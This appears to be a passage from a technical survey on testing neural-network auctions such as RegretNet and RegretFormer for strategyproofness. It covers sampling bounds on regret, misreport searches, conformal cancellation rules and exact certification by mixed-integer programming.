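The bounds so far assume that the tester knows the best misreport at every sampled profile. In an appendix, Dütting and colleagues instead use the best of Q misreports drawn at random for each profile. They assume that utility is a Lipschitz function of the report, meaning that changing the report changes utility by at most a constant ℒ times the size of the change. A random misreport close to the best one is then almost as profitable.

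The number of misreports this takes grows with the number of items. Suppose ℒ = 1 and the tester wants to come within 0.01 of the best utility. A misreport does so if it is within 0.01 of the best one on every item. With two items, a random misreport may have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being that close, and the tester then needs about 46,000 misreports to be 99 per cent sure of finding one at a single profile. With ten items, she needs about 5 × 10²⁰. In the theorem, the extra error shrinks like Q^(−1/D), where D is the number of values in a type, so halving it takes four times as many misreports for two items and 1,024 times as many for ten.

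Dütting and colleagues also trained networks this way, with 100 random misreports per profile. For settings with two items, training took less than two hours, about a quarter of the usual time, and revenue and regret were similar. With ten items, regret was higher than under gradient ascent because 100 misreports were too few. Gradient ascent needs to try fewer misreports, but the theorem does not cover it, and it can stop far from the best misreport.

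The Lipschitz constant ℒ matters as much as the number of items. Many optimal auctions have sharp boundaries where a slightly higher bid wins an item, so a network that approximates them closely has a large ℒ. With ℒ = 10 instead of 1, the two-item tester needs 100 times as many misreports.

### From the average to the tail

The earlier limit on how often large regrets can occur follows from Markov's inequality. If a share q of profiles have regret above t, those profiles alone add more than q·t to the average. An expected regret of r therefore leaves at most a share r/t of profiles with regret above t. With an expected regret of 0.001, at most 10 per cent of profiles can have regret above 0.01, and at most 1 per cent can have regret above 0.1.

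These percentages assume the expected regret is known. If a test has proved only that the expected regret is below 0.016, the bound on the chance of regret above 0.1 rises to 16 per cent.

Counting large regrets directly gives a much tighter bound than applying Markov's inequality to the average. In the two-bidder, two-item test by Lotan and colleagues, the largest regret among 10,000 sampled profiles was 0.039. If more than 0.03 per cent of all profiles had a larger regret, the chance of a sample this size missing them all would be below 5 per cent. So with 95 per cent confidence, at most 0.03 per cent of profiles have a regret above 0.039, as measured by the search. Markov's inequality, applied to the average regret of 0.007, gives a bound of 18 per cent.

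The largest regret found depends on how many profiles are tested. For two bidders and three items, Lotan and colleagues measured an average regret of 0.011 and a maximum of 0.164, and the maximum kept rising as they tested more profiles.

Consider an auction that is perfectly truthful except at 1 profile in 10,000, where one bidder's regret is 1, the largest possible. A test on 10,000 random profiles misses the flaw entirely with probability

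(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37 per cent.

Cutting that chance to 5 per cent takes about 30,000 profiles, and cutting it to 1 per cent takes about 46,000.

Even a test that includes a profile with the flaw may not reveal it. One such profile raises the bidder's average regret by only 0.0001, and Dütting and colleagues report most of their results as "<0.001". A flaw five times as common would add about 0.0005, and the average could still be reported that way. A published average is therefore much more useful alongside the maximum regret and the number of profiles with regret above a few thresholds.

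Sampling more profiles helps only to find flaws that occur at rare true profiles. Suppose the auction gives all the items for free to any bidder whose bid falls in one very narrow range. Any type can submit such a bid, so nearly every profile has high regret. However many profiles the tester samples, she will find this flaw only if her misreport search tries a bid in that range.

### What a bidder can gain without seeing the other bids

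Balcan and colleagues estimate the ex interim gain from N sampled profiles of the rivals' types. For each pair of a true type and a misreport, they average the gain over those profiles, and they take the largest average as the estimate. Because the method goes through all of the bidder's own types instead of sampling them, the guarantee covers every type, however rare. The method assumes that bidders' types are independent, so it can use the same sample of rivals for each of the bidder's types.

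Some pairs will look profitable by chance, and the size of this error depends on the pseudo-dimension d of the bidder's utility functions. To find d, take a set of rival profiles and give each one a threshold. If the functions can fall above and below these thresholds in every possible pattern, they are flexible enough to fit that set. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set they can fit. For a first-price auction of one item, where the winner pays her own bid, it is 2. The sampling error is at most

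2√((2d/N)·log(eN/d)) + 2√(log(2n/α)/(2N)).

With two bidders and 99 per cent confidence, the error is about 0.16 for 10,000 samples and 0.02 for a million. An error of 0.02 is acceptable for a first-price auction, because a bidder with value 1 who faces one truthful rival with a value uniform on [0,1] gains 0.25 by bidding one half instead of her true value. The same error would be too large to check a supposed violation of 0.001 in a learned auction.

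There are infinitely many pairs of types and misreports to check, so Balcan and colleagues restrict both to a grid. But utility jumps when a bid overtakes a rival's, and the profitable bids may lie between grid points. They illustrate this with a first-price auction, a bidder who values the item at 1, and the grid 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1. If four sampled rivals bid 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5, the best possible average gain is 0.3, and the best grid bid gains 0.25. If all four bid between 31/40 and 34/40, the best gain is 0.15, from a bid just above 34/40, but no grid bid gains anything, because a bid of 3/4 or less always loses and a bid of 1 leaves no profit.

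Dispersion is the condition that rules out such clusters. The utility functions are (w, k)-dispersed if, within distance w of any point, at most k of them have a jump. A grid with spacing w then adds an error of at most 4Sw + 8k/N, where S is the steepest slope between jumps. In a first-price auction of one item, S is 1. If no bidder's value has a probability density above κ, the jumps are usually spread out enough for w to be of order 1/(κ√N) and k of order n√N, apart from logarithms. The total error is then of order

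(n + 1/κ)/√N,

again apart from logarithms, so halving it takes about four times as many samples.

When the jumps cluster, a greedy procedure can choose the pairs instead. It keeps adding pairs whose gains across the sample differ from those of the pairs already chosen. This works for any type space but may be hard to compute.

Balcan and colleagues derive rates for several common formats, including the auctions that sell search advertisements and treasury bills. The rate worsens quickly when bidders bid on bundles. For a first-price auction of ℓ items, the n in the rate becomes (n + 1)^(2ℓ)·√ℓ, which is about 11 billion for two bidders and ten items. The grid also becomes unmanageable for learned auctions. With 100 levels per item and additive values, there are 100 million pairs of type and misreport for two items and 10⁴⁰ for ten.

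They also estimate an ex ante gain, which averages over the bidder's own type as well. The resulting guarantee is weaker, but it allows the bidders' types to be correlated in any way.

### Why the worst case stays out of reach

Dütting and colleagues' theorem bounds expected ex post regret, which is compatible with Balcan and colleagues' exclusion of ex post and dominant-strategy violations, which they treat as worst-case. "Ex post" describes what the bidder knows when she picks her lie, and the tester can then take either the average or the maximum over profiles.

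| Measure | Bidder's own type | Rivals' types | When she picks her lie | Can samples alone bound it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst ex post regret | Worst case | Worst case | Knowing the rivals' types | No |
| Expected ex post regret | Average | Average | Knowing the rivals' types | Yes |
| Ex interim gain | Worst case | Average | Not knowing them | Yes |
| Ex ante gain | Average | Average | Not knowing them | Yes |

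Finding the maximum regret over lies at a sampled profile is a computing problem, since the tester has the mechanism and can try as many misreports as she likes. The maximum over profiles also depends on profiles she never sampled. For example, the auction with a flaw at 1 profile in 10,000 and the same auction without it differ by 0.0001 in expected regret and by 1 in worst regret, yet a sample of 10,000 profiles gives identical results for both 37 per cent of the time. As the flaw becomes rarer, that chance approaches 100 per cent while the worst regret stays at 1. No method that uses only the results at sampled profiles can reliably tell the two auctions apart, so a bound on the worst case has to use something else, such as the network's weights.

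### Cancelling auctions that look risky

Lotan and colleagues accept that some profiles will have high regret and try to avoid running the auction on those profiles. They train a second network to predict each bidder's regret from the bids, then correct its output with conformal prediction, a general method for putting error margins on any model's predictions.

The correction uses K new profiles, the calibration set. For each of them, the seller computes the highest regret of any bidder and subtracts the network's prediction. She sorts these errors and takes the one at rank (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, as her margin q. With 10,000 profiles and α = 1 per cent, that is the 9,901st smallest. When new bids arrive, she runs the auction only if

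predicted regret + q ≤ ℓ,

where ℓ is the highest regret she is willing to tolerate. Otherwise she cancels the sale.

If an accepted auction has regret above ℓ, the prediction must have been too low by more than q. The proof assumes that the new profile and the calibration profiles are independent draws from one distribution. The new error is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 errors, so it exceeds q with probability at most α. This bound holds no matter how inaccurate the regret predictor is, although an inaccurate one leads to more cancellations. The bound no longer holds if the bidders' values or their way of bidding change after calibration.

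The guarantee is therefore

P(the auction is accepted and its regret exceeds ℓ) ≤ α.

Lotan and colleagues describe the guarantee as applying to accepted auctions, but their proof bounds the probability that an auction is accepted and also has regret above the limit ℓ. Among accepted auctions, the probability of excessive regret can be as high as α divided by the acceptance rate. With α at 1 per cent and 89 per cent of auctions accepted, that is 1.1 per cent, a trivial difference. If a strict limit left only 2 per cent accepted, up to half of those could exceed it. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, and it doesn't limit how far regret can exceed ℓ.

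The calibration procedure requires the "actual" regret at each profile. The experiments seem to estimate it with an optimisation loop like RegretNet's. If so, the 99 per cent figure applies to the regret that the same search would find on a new profile. If the search typically finds only half of the true regret, the calibrated rule will allow true regrets of up to about 2ℓ.

| Bidders × items | RegretNet revenue | RegretNet largest regret | Limit ℓ | Largest regret accepted | Share accepted | Revenue with the rule | Revenue if cancelled sales earn nothing |
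|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 0.93 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 89.2% | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 2×3 | 1.41 | 0.164 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 94.4% | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| 3×5 | 2.93 | 0.121 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 93.4% | 2.67 | 2.49 |

The last column is the share accepted times the revenue with the rule. This assumes that the published revenue leaves out cancelled sales rather than counting them as zero. The spread of the 3×5 results supports this assumption. If 6.6 per cent of sales had counted as zero, the standard deviation would be at least 0.71, but Lotan and colleagues report 0.38.

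On that reading, the 2×2 seller earns about 0.82, less than the 0.876 of the best known strategyproof auction. Lotan and colleagues instead estimate that a truthful network, AMenuNet, earns about 45 per cent less than their method. Their table gives revenue of 0.43 for AMenuNet and 0.42 for separate Myerson auctions. But with two bidders and values uniform on [0,1], a Myerson auction earns 5/12 per item, or 0.83 for two items, so the table's lower figures must come from a different setting or a different unit.

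A more basic problem is that the acceptance rule is part of the mechanism, because the bids determine whether the sale goes ahead. At an accepted profile, this gives bidders no new reason to lie, since a truthful bidder never gains from a cancellation. But at a rejected profile, truthful bidders get nothing, and a bidder may be able to make the sale go ahead by lying.

Suppose a seller runs the toy auction, predicts its regret perfectly from the bids and cancels whenever the regret exceeds 0.01. This happens when the bids are more than 0.5 apart. If the true values are 0.9 and 0.1, truthful bids lead to a cancellation, and the first bidder gains nothing. If she bids 0.11 instead, she wins, pays about 0.1 and gains almost 0.8. The cancellation rule therefore raises her regret from 0.016 to about 0.8.

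## Searching a finished mechanism for profitable misreports

After training, a tester can fix the weights and run the misreport search again with as much computing time as she has. Most of the regret averages in the previous section came from searches like this. The sampling bounds apply to the regret that the search finds. If the search misses the best lies on the test profiles, it will probably miss them on new profiles too, and the bounds will then hold for a measured regret that is lower than the true regret.

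### What a search can prove

Estimated regret never exceeds true regret at any profile, so its average over a sample never exceeds the average true regret over that sample. A search therefore gives only a lower bound on regret.

A high regret estimate is much stronger evidence of a violation than a low one is of truthfulness. Anyone who has the network can check a profitable lie by entering it and recomputing the bidder's utility, but they can't check in the same way that no better lie exists. An estimated regret of 0.05 therefore proves a violation even if the search was crude, while an estimate of 0.0001 could come from a nearly truthful auction or from a search that got stuck. A tester who runs several searches can keep the most profitable lie found at each profile, and the average of those gains is still a lower bound on the average regret over those profiles.

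A gradient search has three main settings: the number of random starting bids, the number of steps from each, and the learning rate, which is the step size γ. The toy auction, in which the winner pays 0.98 times the lower bid plus 0.02 times her own, shows how poor settings can make the search miss profitable lies. Suppose again that the true values are 0.9 and 0.5, so that the first bidder's regret is 0.008. At a starting bid of 0.8, the slope of her utility with respect to her bid is −0.02. With a learning rate of 0.001, 300 steps lower the bid by only 0.006, and the resulting lie gains 0.0021. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step lowers the bid by 0.002, and after about 150 steps the bid falls below the rival's 0.5. The bidder then loses the item, and the search stops moving because the slope is zero. A tester who runs 2,000 steps at this larger rate and checks only the final bids will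 find no profitable lie from any starting bid.

Trained networks have steep slopes where the toy auction has a discontinuity. A search for profitable misreports can still miss one if its steps are too small to reach it or so large that they skip over a narrow peak.

### Four models, four searches

You and colleagues ran the official code of four models, RegretNet, ALGnet, RegretFormer and CITransNet, and compared how each one's designers had tested it. Duan, Tang and colleagues (2022) built CITransNet, described in *A Context-Integrated Transformer-Based Neural Network for Auction Design*, for auctions where the seller also has public information about the bidders and items. Like RegretFormer, it uses attention layers.

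| Model | Random starts | Steps from each | Learning rate | Regret in 3×10, model's own search | Regret in 3×10, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.00162 | 0.00162 |
| ALGnet | 300 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.00156 | 0.00473 |
| RegretFormer | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.00517 | 0.366 |
| CITransNet | 100 | 200 | 0.001 | 0.00024 | 0.00482 |

The last column uses You et al.'s own guided search, described below. CITransNet's values come from a different distribution, so only the change within its row is informative.

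For each bidder and profile, RegretNet's search takes two million gradient steps and RegretFormer's takes a thousand. ALGnet appears slightly more truthful than RegretNet according to the models' own figures, but the guided search finds almost three times as much regret in ALGnet as in RegretNet.

To separate the effect of the search from that of the network, You et al. swapped the search settings among ALGnet, RegretFormer and RegretNet in the 3×10 case. ALGnet's measured regret rose from 0.00156 to 0.00389 with RegretFormer's settings and to 0.00478 with RegretNet's. RegretFormer's rose from 0.00517 to 0.0106 with RegretNet's settings and to 0.144, a 28-fold increase, with ALGnet's. But RegretNet's fell to 0.0004 with ALGnet's settings, a quarter of its value with its own.

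No single choice of search settings was strongest for every network, and searches that used more computation did not reliably find more regret. ALGnet's search takes less than a twentieth as many steps as RegretNet's, yet it found almost 14 times as much regret in RegretFormer. You et al. attribute this to the smaller learning rate of ALGnet's search. RegretFormer's training may also play a part. It used a search with a learning rate of 0.1, so it would have removed the profitable misreports that such a search can find and left those that it steps over.

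The number of steps mattered most for ALGnet. With 300 starts in the 3×10 setting, regret rose as follows:

| Steps | Estimated regret | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00014 | 0.6 |
| 300 (ALGnet's own setting) | 0.00156 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 0.00389 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.00463 | 6.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.00467 | 13.9 |

Raising the number of starts to 1,000 at 2,000 steps increased the measured regret only to 0.00478 and took nearly 48 hours. With five bidders and ten items, a three-hour search found regret of 0.00015, and a nine-day search found 0.00524.

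The levelling off after 1,000 steps shows that more searching of this kind would find little additional regret in ALGnet, but the true regret could still be higher.

### Changing one bid at a time

You and colleagues also derive a lower bound that needs no gradient steps. Let the bidder lie about item j only and report her true values for all the others. Her one-item regret is

regretᵢⱼ(v) = max over bⱼ of [ uᵢ(vᵢ; (bⱼ, vᵢ,₋ⱼ), v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ],

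where vᵢ,₋ⱼ stands for her true values for the other items. A lie about one item is one of the lies she could tell, so the best lie overall is at least as profitable:

regretᵢ(v) ≥ maxⱼ regretᵢⱼ(v).

A tester can compute the right-hand side by trying a grid of bids for each item in turn. With 1,000 bids per item and ten items, this means testing 10,000 lies per bidder, whereas a grid over all ten items at once would have 10³⁰. The bound holds even if the grid is coarse, because every grid point is a lie the bidder could tell. In the 3×10 setting, the whole calculation took about five minutes.

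For ALGnet, the lower bound on regret averaged 0.00217, but the model's own search had given an estimate of 0.00156. That estimate must be too low, because the search could change all ten bids and still found a smaller gain than a bidder can get by changing one.

The 0.00156 comes from You and colleagues' run of ALGnet's code with its original test settings. Rahme and colleagues had published 0.00193, with a standard deviation of 0.00033 across five runs. Their figure is also below 0.00217, but it comes from different trained networks, so the bound doesn't strictly apply.

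An estimate that passes this test can still be far too low. In the 5×10 setting, ALGnet's own search gave 0.00248, close to the bound of 0.00249, but stronger searches found more than twice as much.

The bound is loose when the best misreport changes several bids at once. You et al. therefore also add up a bidder's one-item regrets to approximate her true regret. The sum can be higher or lower than the true regret, but with m items it is at most m times as large, because no one-item regret can exceed the true regret.

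Suppose a seller gives a single bidder both of two items whatever she bids. He charges 0.5 if both bids are at least 0.5, and nothing otherwise. A bidder who values each item at 1 can avoid the charge by lowering either bid below 0.5, so each one-item regret is 0.5. Their sum is 1, twice her true regret. Now suppose the seller waives the charge only if both bids are below 0.5. Lowering only one bid doesn't avoid the charge, so both one-item regrets and their sum are zero, although she could save 0.5 by lowering both bids below 0.5.

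The sum was fairly close for ALGnet. It was 0.00077 in the 2×2 setting, where the true figure was 0.00072, and 0.00628 in the 3×10 setting, where the strongest searches found about 0.0047. You and colleagues acknowledge that the sum isn't an upper bound, but expect it to fall far short only in mechanisms that violate incentive compatibility badly, which are the ones a tester most needs to catch.

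### Starting from the one-item lies

The guided search builds its starting points for gradient ascent from the best one-item lies. One start combines the best lie for every item in one report. Another m starts each use the best lie for one item and the truth for the rest. The tester can add three groups of k starts: random variations on the combined lie, random variations on the true values, and random bids.

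With two items, You et al. could check the guided search against an exhaustive search over the grid. In the 2×2 setting, the guided search found a gain from misreporting of 0.00071, compared with the true value of 0.00072. In the 5×2 setting, it found 0.00038 of 0.00039 and took nine minutes instead of 86 hours. But ALGnet's own search was just as accurate in both settings, so these tests show that the guided search is fast, not that it is better at finding profitable misreports.

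The evidence for that comes from the ten-item case, where an exhaustive search is impossible. In the 5×10 setting, the guided search found 0.00525 in 1.2 hours, about 180 times faster than the nine-day search, which found 0.00524. The guided search needed only 11 starts because You and colleagues left out the random groups for ALGnet.

RegretNet's figures hardly moved. They stayed the same in the 1×2, 2×2 and 3×10 settings and rose from 0.00472 to 0.00525 in the 5×10 setting. RegretFormer's changed enormously:

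| Setting | Regret budget, share of revenue | Revenue | Regret, own search | Regret, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×2 | 0.1% | 0.575 | 0.00121 | 0.00171 |
| 1×2 | 0.01% | 0.555 | 0.00009 | 0.00021 |
| 2×2 | 0.1% | 0.902 | 0.00059 | 0.0217 |
| 2×2 | 0.01% | 0.862 | 0.00004 | 0.0183 |
| 2×5 | 0.1% | 2.46 | 0.00154 | 0.0426 |
| 3×10 | 0.1% | 6.18 | 0.00517 | 0.366 |

In the 3×10 setting, the increase is "over 70 times", according to a May 2026 conference abstract by You and colleagues. If the figure is an average per bidder, as in the models' own papers, a bidder could gain about 18 per cent of her average payment by lying. RegretFormer's revenue in this setting was well above that of RegretNet and ALGnet, but much of that lead may depend on bidders not telling such lies.

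In the two 2×2 auctions, a regret budget ten times tighter cut the regret found by RegretFormer's own search by 93 per cent. It cut the regret found by the guided search by only 15 per cent, because training had mostly removed the misreports that a weak search could find.

Revenue alone would have identified only one of these two auctions as not strategyproof. The first earned 0.902, above the limit of 0.892 that Jiang and colleagues proved for any strategyproof auction in that setting. The second earned 0.862, less than the best known strategyproof auction, but its bidders could still gain 0.018 on average by lying.

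The retrained RegretFormer that You and colleagues tested may have been less truthful than the original, so the 0.366 doesn't necessarily apply to the original. Using RegretFormer's own test settings, they measured 0.00517 in the 3×10 setting, where Ivanov and colleagues had published 0.00179. But they also found large hidden violations in the 2×2 and 2×5 settings, where the figures from the same test were much closer to the published ones.

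The RegretFormer results also cast doubt on the benchmark search used for ALGnet. You et al. describe a search with 1,000 starts and 2,000 steps as near optimal for large auctions. RegretNet's settings amount to the same search, which found a regret of 0.0106 in the 3×10 RegretFormer, less than 3 per cent of what the guided search found. The two methods agree for ALGnet, which is reassuring, but either could miss most of the regret in another network.

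The guided search has its own parameters. For RegretFormer, You and colleagues set k to 80, which gives 251 starts in the 3×10 setting, because a smaller pool didn't converge. A tester with an unfamiliar network has to decide when the pool is large enough. The result is a lower bound whatever size she chooses, and so is the 0.366.

### Lies borrowed from other networks

When Ivanov and colleagues introduced RegretFormer, they worried that its higher revenue might have come from a less accurate regret estimate. A gradient search follows gradients through the network's own layers, so its accuracy could depend on the architecture. RegretFormer passed both of the checks they devised.

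The first check tests misreports found for one network on another. In the 3×10 setting, misreports computed for RegretFormer itself gained 0.0022, while those computed for RegretNet and EquivariantNet gained 0.0018 on RegretFormer. Since the misreports from the other networks did no better, Ivanov and colleagues found no sign that RegretFormer's regret had been underestimated.

The check did find a problem with EquivariantNet when each network was trained on ten auction sizes at once: the search against EquivariantNet had missed more profitable misreports. With two bidders and seven items, the misreports from that search gained 0.0036, while misreports found for RegretFormer gained 0.0195 when used on EquivariantNet.

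Misreports found for one network often work poorly on another. In the 3×10 setting, misreports found for RegretFormer gained only 0.00012 on RegretNet, while those found for RegretNet itself gained 0.00198. If the search on RegretNet had failed, the borrowed misreports would have revealed only 6 per cent of that regret. All the searches also used the same settings, so a weakness in those settings would have affected every network in the comparison.

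For the second check, Ivanov and colleagues trained a RegretNet to imitate RegretFormer's allocations and payments, searched the imitation for profitable lies and tried them on the original. In the 3×10 setting, these lies gained bidders 0.0026 on RegretFormer, compared with 0.0024 for lies found by searching RegretFormer itself. The imitation's revenue was within 0.3 per cent of the original's, but its regret was 0.027, more than ten times as high, so two networks with almost the same revenue can differ greatly in how much bidders gain by lying. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that the imitation got stuck during training or could not represent an auction as truthful as the original.

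A trained misreport network, like ALGnet's, can also generate misreports. ALGnet uses one such network for all bidders, which works less well when bidders' values come from different distributions and each bidder needs a different kind of misreport. *Enhancing the Misreport Network for Optimal Auction Design* (2023) proposes a separate network for each bidder and changes the testing method. Together, these changes raised detected regret by up to 70 per cent and helped most in such asymmetric auctions. That gain is smaller than the threefold increase from running ALGnet's search for 2,000 steps instead of 300 in the 3×10 setting. The misreport networks can also be used in training.

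### Features that change the measured regret

All these methods test the network by feeding it bids and looking at its outputs. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the numbers inside a trained CITransNet for two bidders and five items. Shortly before its output layers, the network represents each bidder-item pair by 64 numbers. These are hard to interpret individually because each tends to mix several aspects of the auction.

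Kong and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites such numbers as a combination of a few features from a long list. Theirs had 512 features, with at most 32 active for any pair, and was trained to reproduce the original 64 numbers as closely as possible. When they put the reproduced numbers back into CITransNet, the payments in an auction changed by only 0.0005 in total, on average.

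That change is tiny compared with revenue, but not compared with regret, which Duan and colleagues reported as below 0.001 for CITransNet in what appears to be the same setting. Kong and colleagues compare each edited network with the reproduced one instead of the original, so the error doesn't bias the comparison. Strictly, though, their findings about regret apply to the reproduced network.

Next, a language model wrote a short description of each feature and linked it to an outcome such as revenue or a bidder's utility. For example, one feature was described as active when a bidder pays little relative to the value she receives. To test the descriptions, Kong and colleagues had the model predict from them which new auctions would activate each feature. The descriptions were only rough guides, giving a precision of 63 per cent and a recall of 67 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent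 for both from random guessing.

In a stronger test, Kong and colleagues changed the features directly, multiplying each one's activity by 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 and measuring the linked outcome each time. For 165 of the 512 features, the outcome moved steadily in the predicted direction, and the effect remained significant after correcting for the number of features tested. More than half of the 165 affected the share of a bidder's value that she pays.

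Researchers could also compare features in a single-item network with Myerson's optimal auction. One feature was almost inactive when the optimal auction would leave the item unsold, and doubling it brought the network's allocations and payments slightly closer to the optimum. Neither result depends on a misreport search.

For each of the 165 features, Kong and colleagues repeated the search for profitable misreports at all four levels of activity. Estimated regret rose significantly with 26 features and fell significantly with 17. The largest increase came from a feature linked to bidders' utility, which added 0.033 to estimated regret when doubled. The decreases were much smaller, at most about 0.0009 for each unit of activity.

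The search behind Kong and colleagues' regret estimates used 20 random starts and 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, repeated three times. CITransNet's test used the same number of steps and the same learning rate, but 100 starts. In a 2×5 setting that seems to match one of Kong and colleagues' secondary networks, You and colleagues showed that CITransNet's search had found a regret of only 0.00011 when the true regret was at least 0.00069. Kong and colleagues' estimates are therefore probably well below the true regret.

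The search uses Adam, a variant of gradient ascent in which each step usually moves a bid by no more than about the learning rate, so a bid can travel about 0.2 in 200 steps. With five items, a random start has roughly a 1 per cent chance of being within 0.2 of a given misreport on every item, and less if the misreport is near the edge of the range. With sixty starts, the chance that at least one could reach the misreport is about 46 per cent.

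The error in estimated regret may differ between levels of activity, in which case it doesn't cancel out in the comparison. Changing a feature can alter a bidder's utility in ways that make lies easier or harder to find, so estimated regret can change when true regret doesn't. Kong and colleagues used the same starting bids at every level, which reduces random variation but doesn't help if all of those starts miss the same lie.

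The largest increases are probably real. A regret of at least 0.033 in the edited network is a proven violation, and it is almost 50 times what the guided search found in a CITransNet of the same size. The decreases are harder to trust, because showing that true regret fell requires an upper bound on regret after the change, which no search provides.

The single-item network is partly an exception, because 20 starts that can each travel 0.2 cover nearly the whole range of its bids. Kong and colleagues found 37 features in that network that raised estimated regret and 43 that lowered it, so features that make an auction more truthful may well exist. For the five-item network, a partial check that would take little compute is to try the lies found at each level of activity at all the other levels. If a lie from the unedited network is just as profitable after a change that seemed to reduce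 regret, the search had only stopped finding it.

Kong and colleagues suggest that designers might eventually adjust such features to balance revenue against incentives. A designer who tested the adjustments with a weak search could be misled. With RegretFormer's tighter budget, measured regret almost vanished but most of the profitable lies remained. For small networks, she could avoid this problem by using integer programming to compute the maximum gain from lying exactly.

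## Exact certificates from integer programming

An upper bound on regret has to cover every lie a bidder could tell, including those no search has tried. Such a bound is possible for a ReLU network because its outputs are piecewise linear. If a bidder's utility is linear in her bids on each piece, linear programming can find the best lie there exactly. There are usually far too many pieces to check one by one, so the method relies on a solver that can rule out many of them at once.

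### A ReLU network as a set of constraints

A mixed-integer program maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Once training has fixed a network's weights, its weighted sums are already linear constraints, so only the ReLUs need to be reformulated. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) shows how to do this.

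Suppose a ReLU receives x and outputs y = max(x, 0), where x always lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the unit is always on and y = x. If u is at most zero, the unit is always off and y = 0. Units of either sort are stable and need no extra variable. An unstable unit, which can be on or off, gets a binary variable a and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

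With a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = x. With a = 0, the first and third force y = 0.

An invented auction with one ReLU shows the method at work. A seller gives a single bidder two items whatever she bids. He charges half her bid for the second item, minus a rebate if her bids total more than 1.5:

y = max(0, b₁ + b₂ − 1.5), payment = b₂/2 − y.

Bids lie between 0 and 1, so l = −1.5, u = 0.5 and the unit is unstable. Suppose the bidder's true values are 0.6 and 0.8. If she bids truthfully, she gets no rebate, pays 0.4 and has a utility of 1. The program maximises 1.4 − b₂/2 + y over her possible bids.

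The solver first lets *a* take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the problem a linear program. The constraints then allow a rebate of up to (b₁ + b₂)/4. With bids of 1 and 0 and *a* = 1/2, the rebate is 0.25 and the bidder's utility appears to be 1.65. No real auction outcome matches this, but relaxing a constraint can only add options, so no lie can give her more than 1.65. Her regret is therefore at most 0.65.

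Next, the solver branches on a. With a = 0 there is no rebate, and her best option is to bid zero for the second item, which gives her 1.4. With a = 1 her best bids are 1 and 1, which earn a rebate of 0.5, cancel the payment and also give her 1.4. Her regret is therefore exactly 0.4.

With k unstable units there can be 2ᵏ combinations to check, but the solver drops a branch once its relaxed bound is no better than the best lie found so far. If time runs out, the highest remaining bound is still a valid upper limit on regret. The solver's speed depends largely on how tight the relaxed bounds are. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) uses the same ReLU, with inputs between 0 and 1, to show why these bounds can be loose. The constraints depend only on the sum entering the unit, not on the individual inputs that produced it. At inputs of 1 and 0,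 they allow an output of 0.25, while the tightest possible convex relaxation gives the correct output of zero.

Tjeng and colleagues verified image classifiers with more than 100,000 ReLUs, proving for given images that no small change to the pixels would alter the label. Small changes leave most units stable. When they computed the bounds l and u for all possible images instead, the average solving time on one classifier rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds. Auctions are closer to this harder case because a lying bidder can submit any bid.

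### Certifying RegretNet one profile at a time

Curry, Goldstein and colleagues were the first to apply this method to learned auctions, in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020). They had to change RegretNet because three of its parts do not fit into a mixed-integer linear program: the softmax in the allocation network, the smooth curve that keeps payment fractions between 0 and 1, and the product of the payment fraction and the reported value of the allocation.

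They replaced the smooth curve with a similar one made of straight pieces, and softmax with sparsemax, which picks the list of probabilities closest to the raw scores. For scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, softmax gives about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, while sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Sparsemax subtracts the same number τ from every score (here 0.1) and replaces negative results with zero, with τ chosen so that the total is one. In a slightly simplified form, the constraints for scores sⱼ and probabilities zⱼ are

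zⱼ = sⱼ − τ + μⱼ, Σⱼ zⱼ = 1, zⱼ ≥ 0, μⱼ ≥ 0, and zⱼ = 0 or μⱼ = 0.

Solvers can branch on the final "or" much as they branch on a ReLU.

The payment is harder to handle because it multiplies the payment fraction, the allocation and the bids, which are all unknowns when the program searches over bids. One option is to keep the product, which preserves individual rationality, and use a slower solver for non-convex programs. The other is to let the network output a payment directly and penalise it during training for charging more than the reported value of the allocation. With the second option, training became unstable, so Curry and colleagues also trained the network to imitate an ordinary RegretNet.

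With two bidders and two items, the network trained this way overcharged in 4.6 per cent of cases, by at most 0.0083. Whenever this happens, the seller can cancel the bidder's purchase without invalidating the certificate, because cancelling can only help a truthful bidder, and a bidder whose lie triggers a cancellation earns nothing.

To speed up the solver, they added a training term that encourages each unit's bounds l and u to have the same sign, which makes the unit stable. In the 1×2 setting, this term cut the average solving time from 25.6 to 7.2 seconds.

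| Setting | IR built in | Stability term | Revenue | Estimated regret | Certified regret | Seconds per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×2 | Yes | No | 0.593 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 25.6 |
| 1×2 | Yes | Yes | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 7.2 |
| 1×2 | No | Yes | 0.568 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.03 |
| 2×2, first bidder | Yes | No | 0.876 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 13.9 |
| 2×2, first bidder | Yes | Yes | 0.874 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 5.8 |
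| 2×2, first bidder | No | Yes | 0.882 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 5.5 |

Gradient search typically found 60 to 80 per cent of the true regret. Curry and colleagues ran the search on 3,000 profiles and the certifier on 1,000 others, but the gap is too large to be due to chance, at about nine standard errors in the fourth row. Their search took 1,000 steps, apparently from a single starting point, so a stronger search might have come closer to the true regret.

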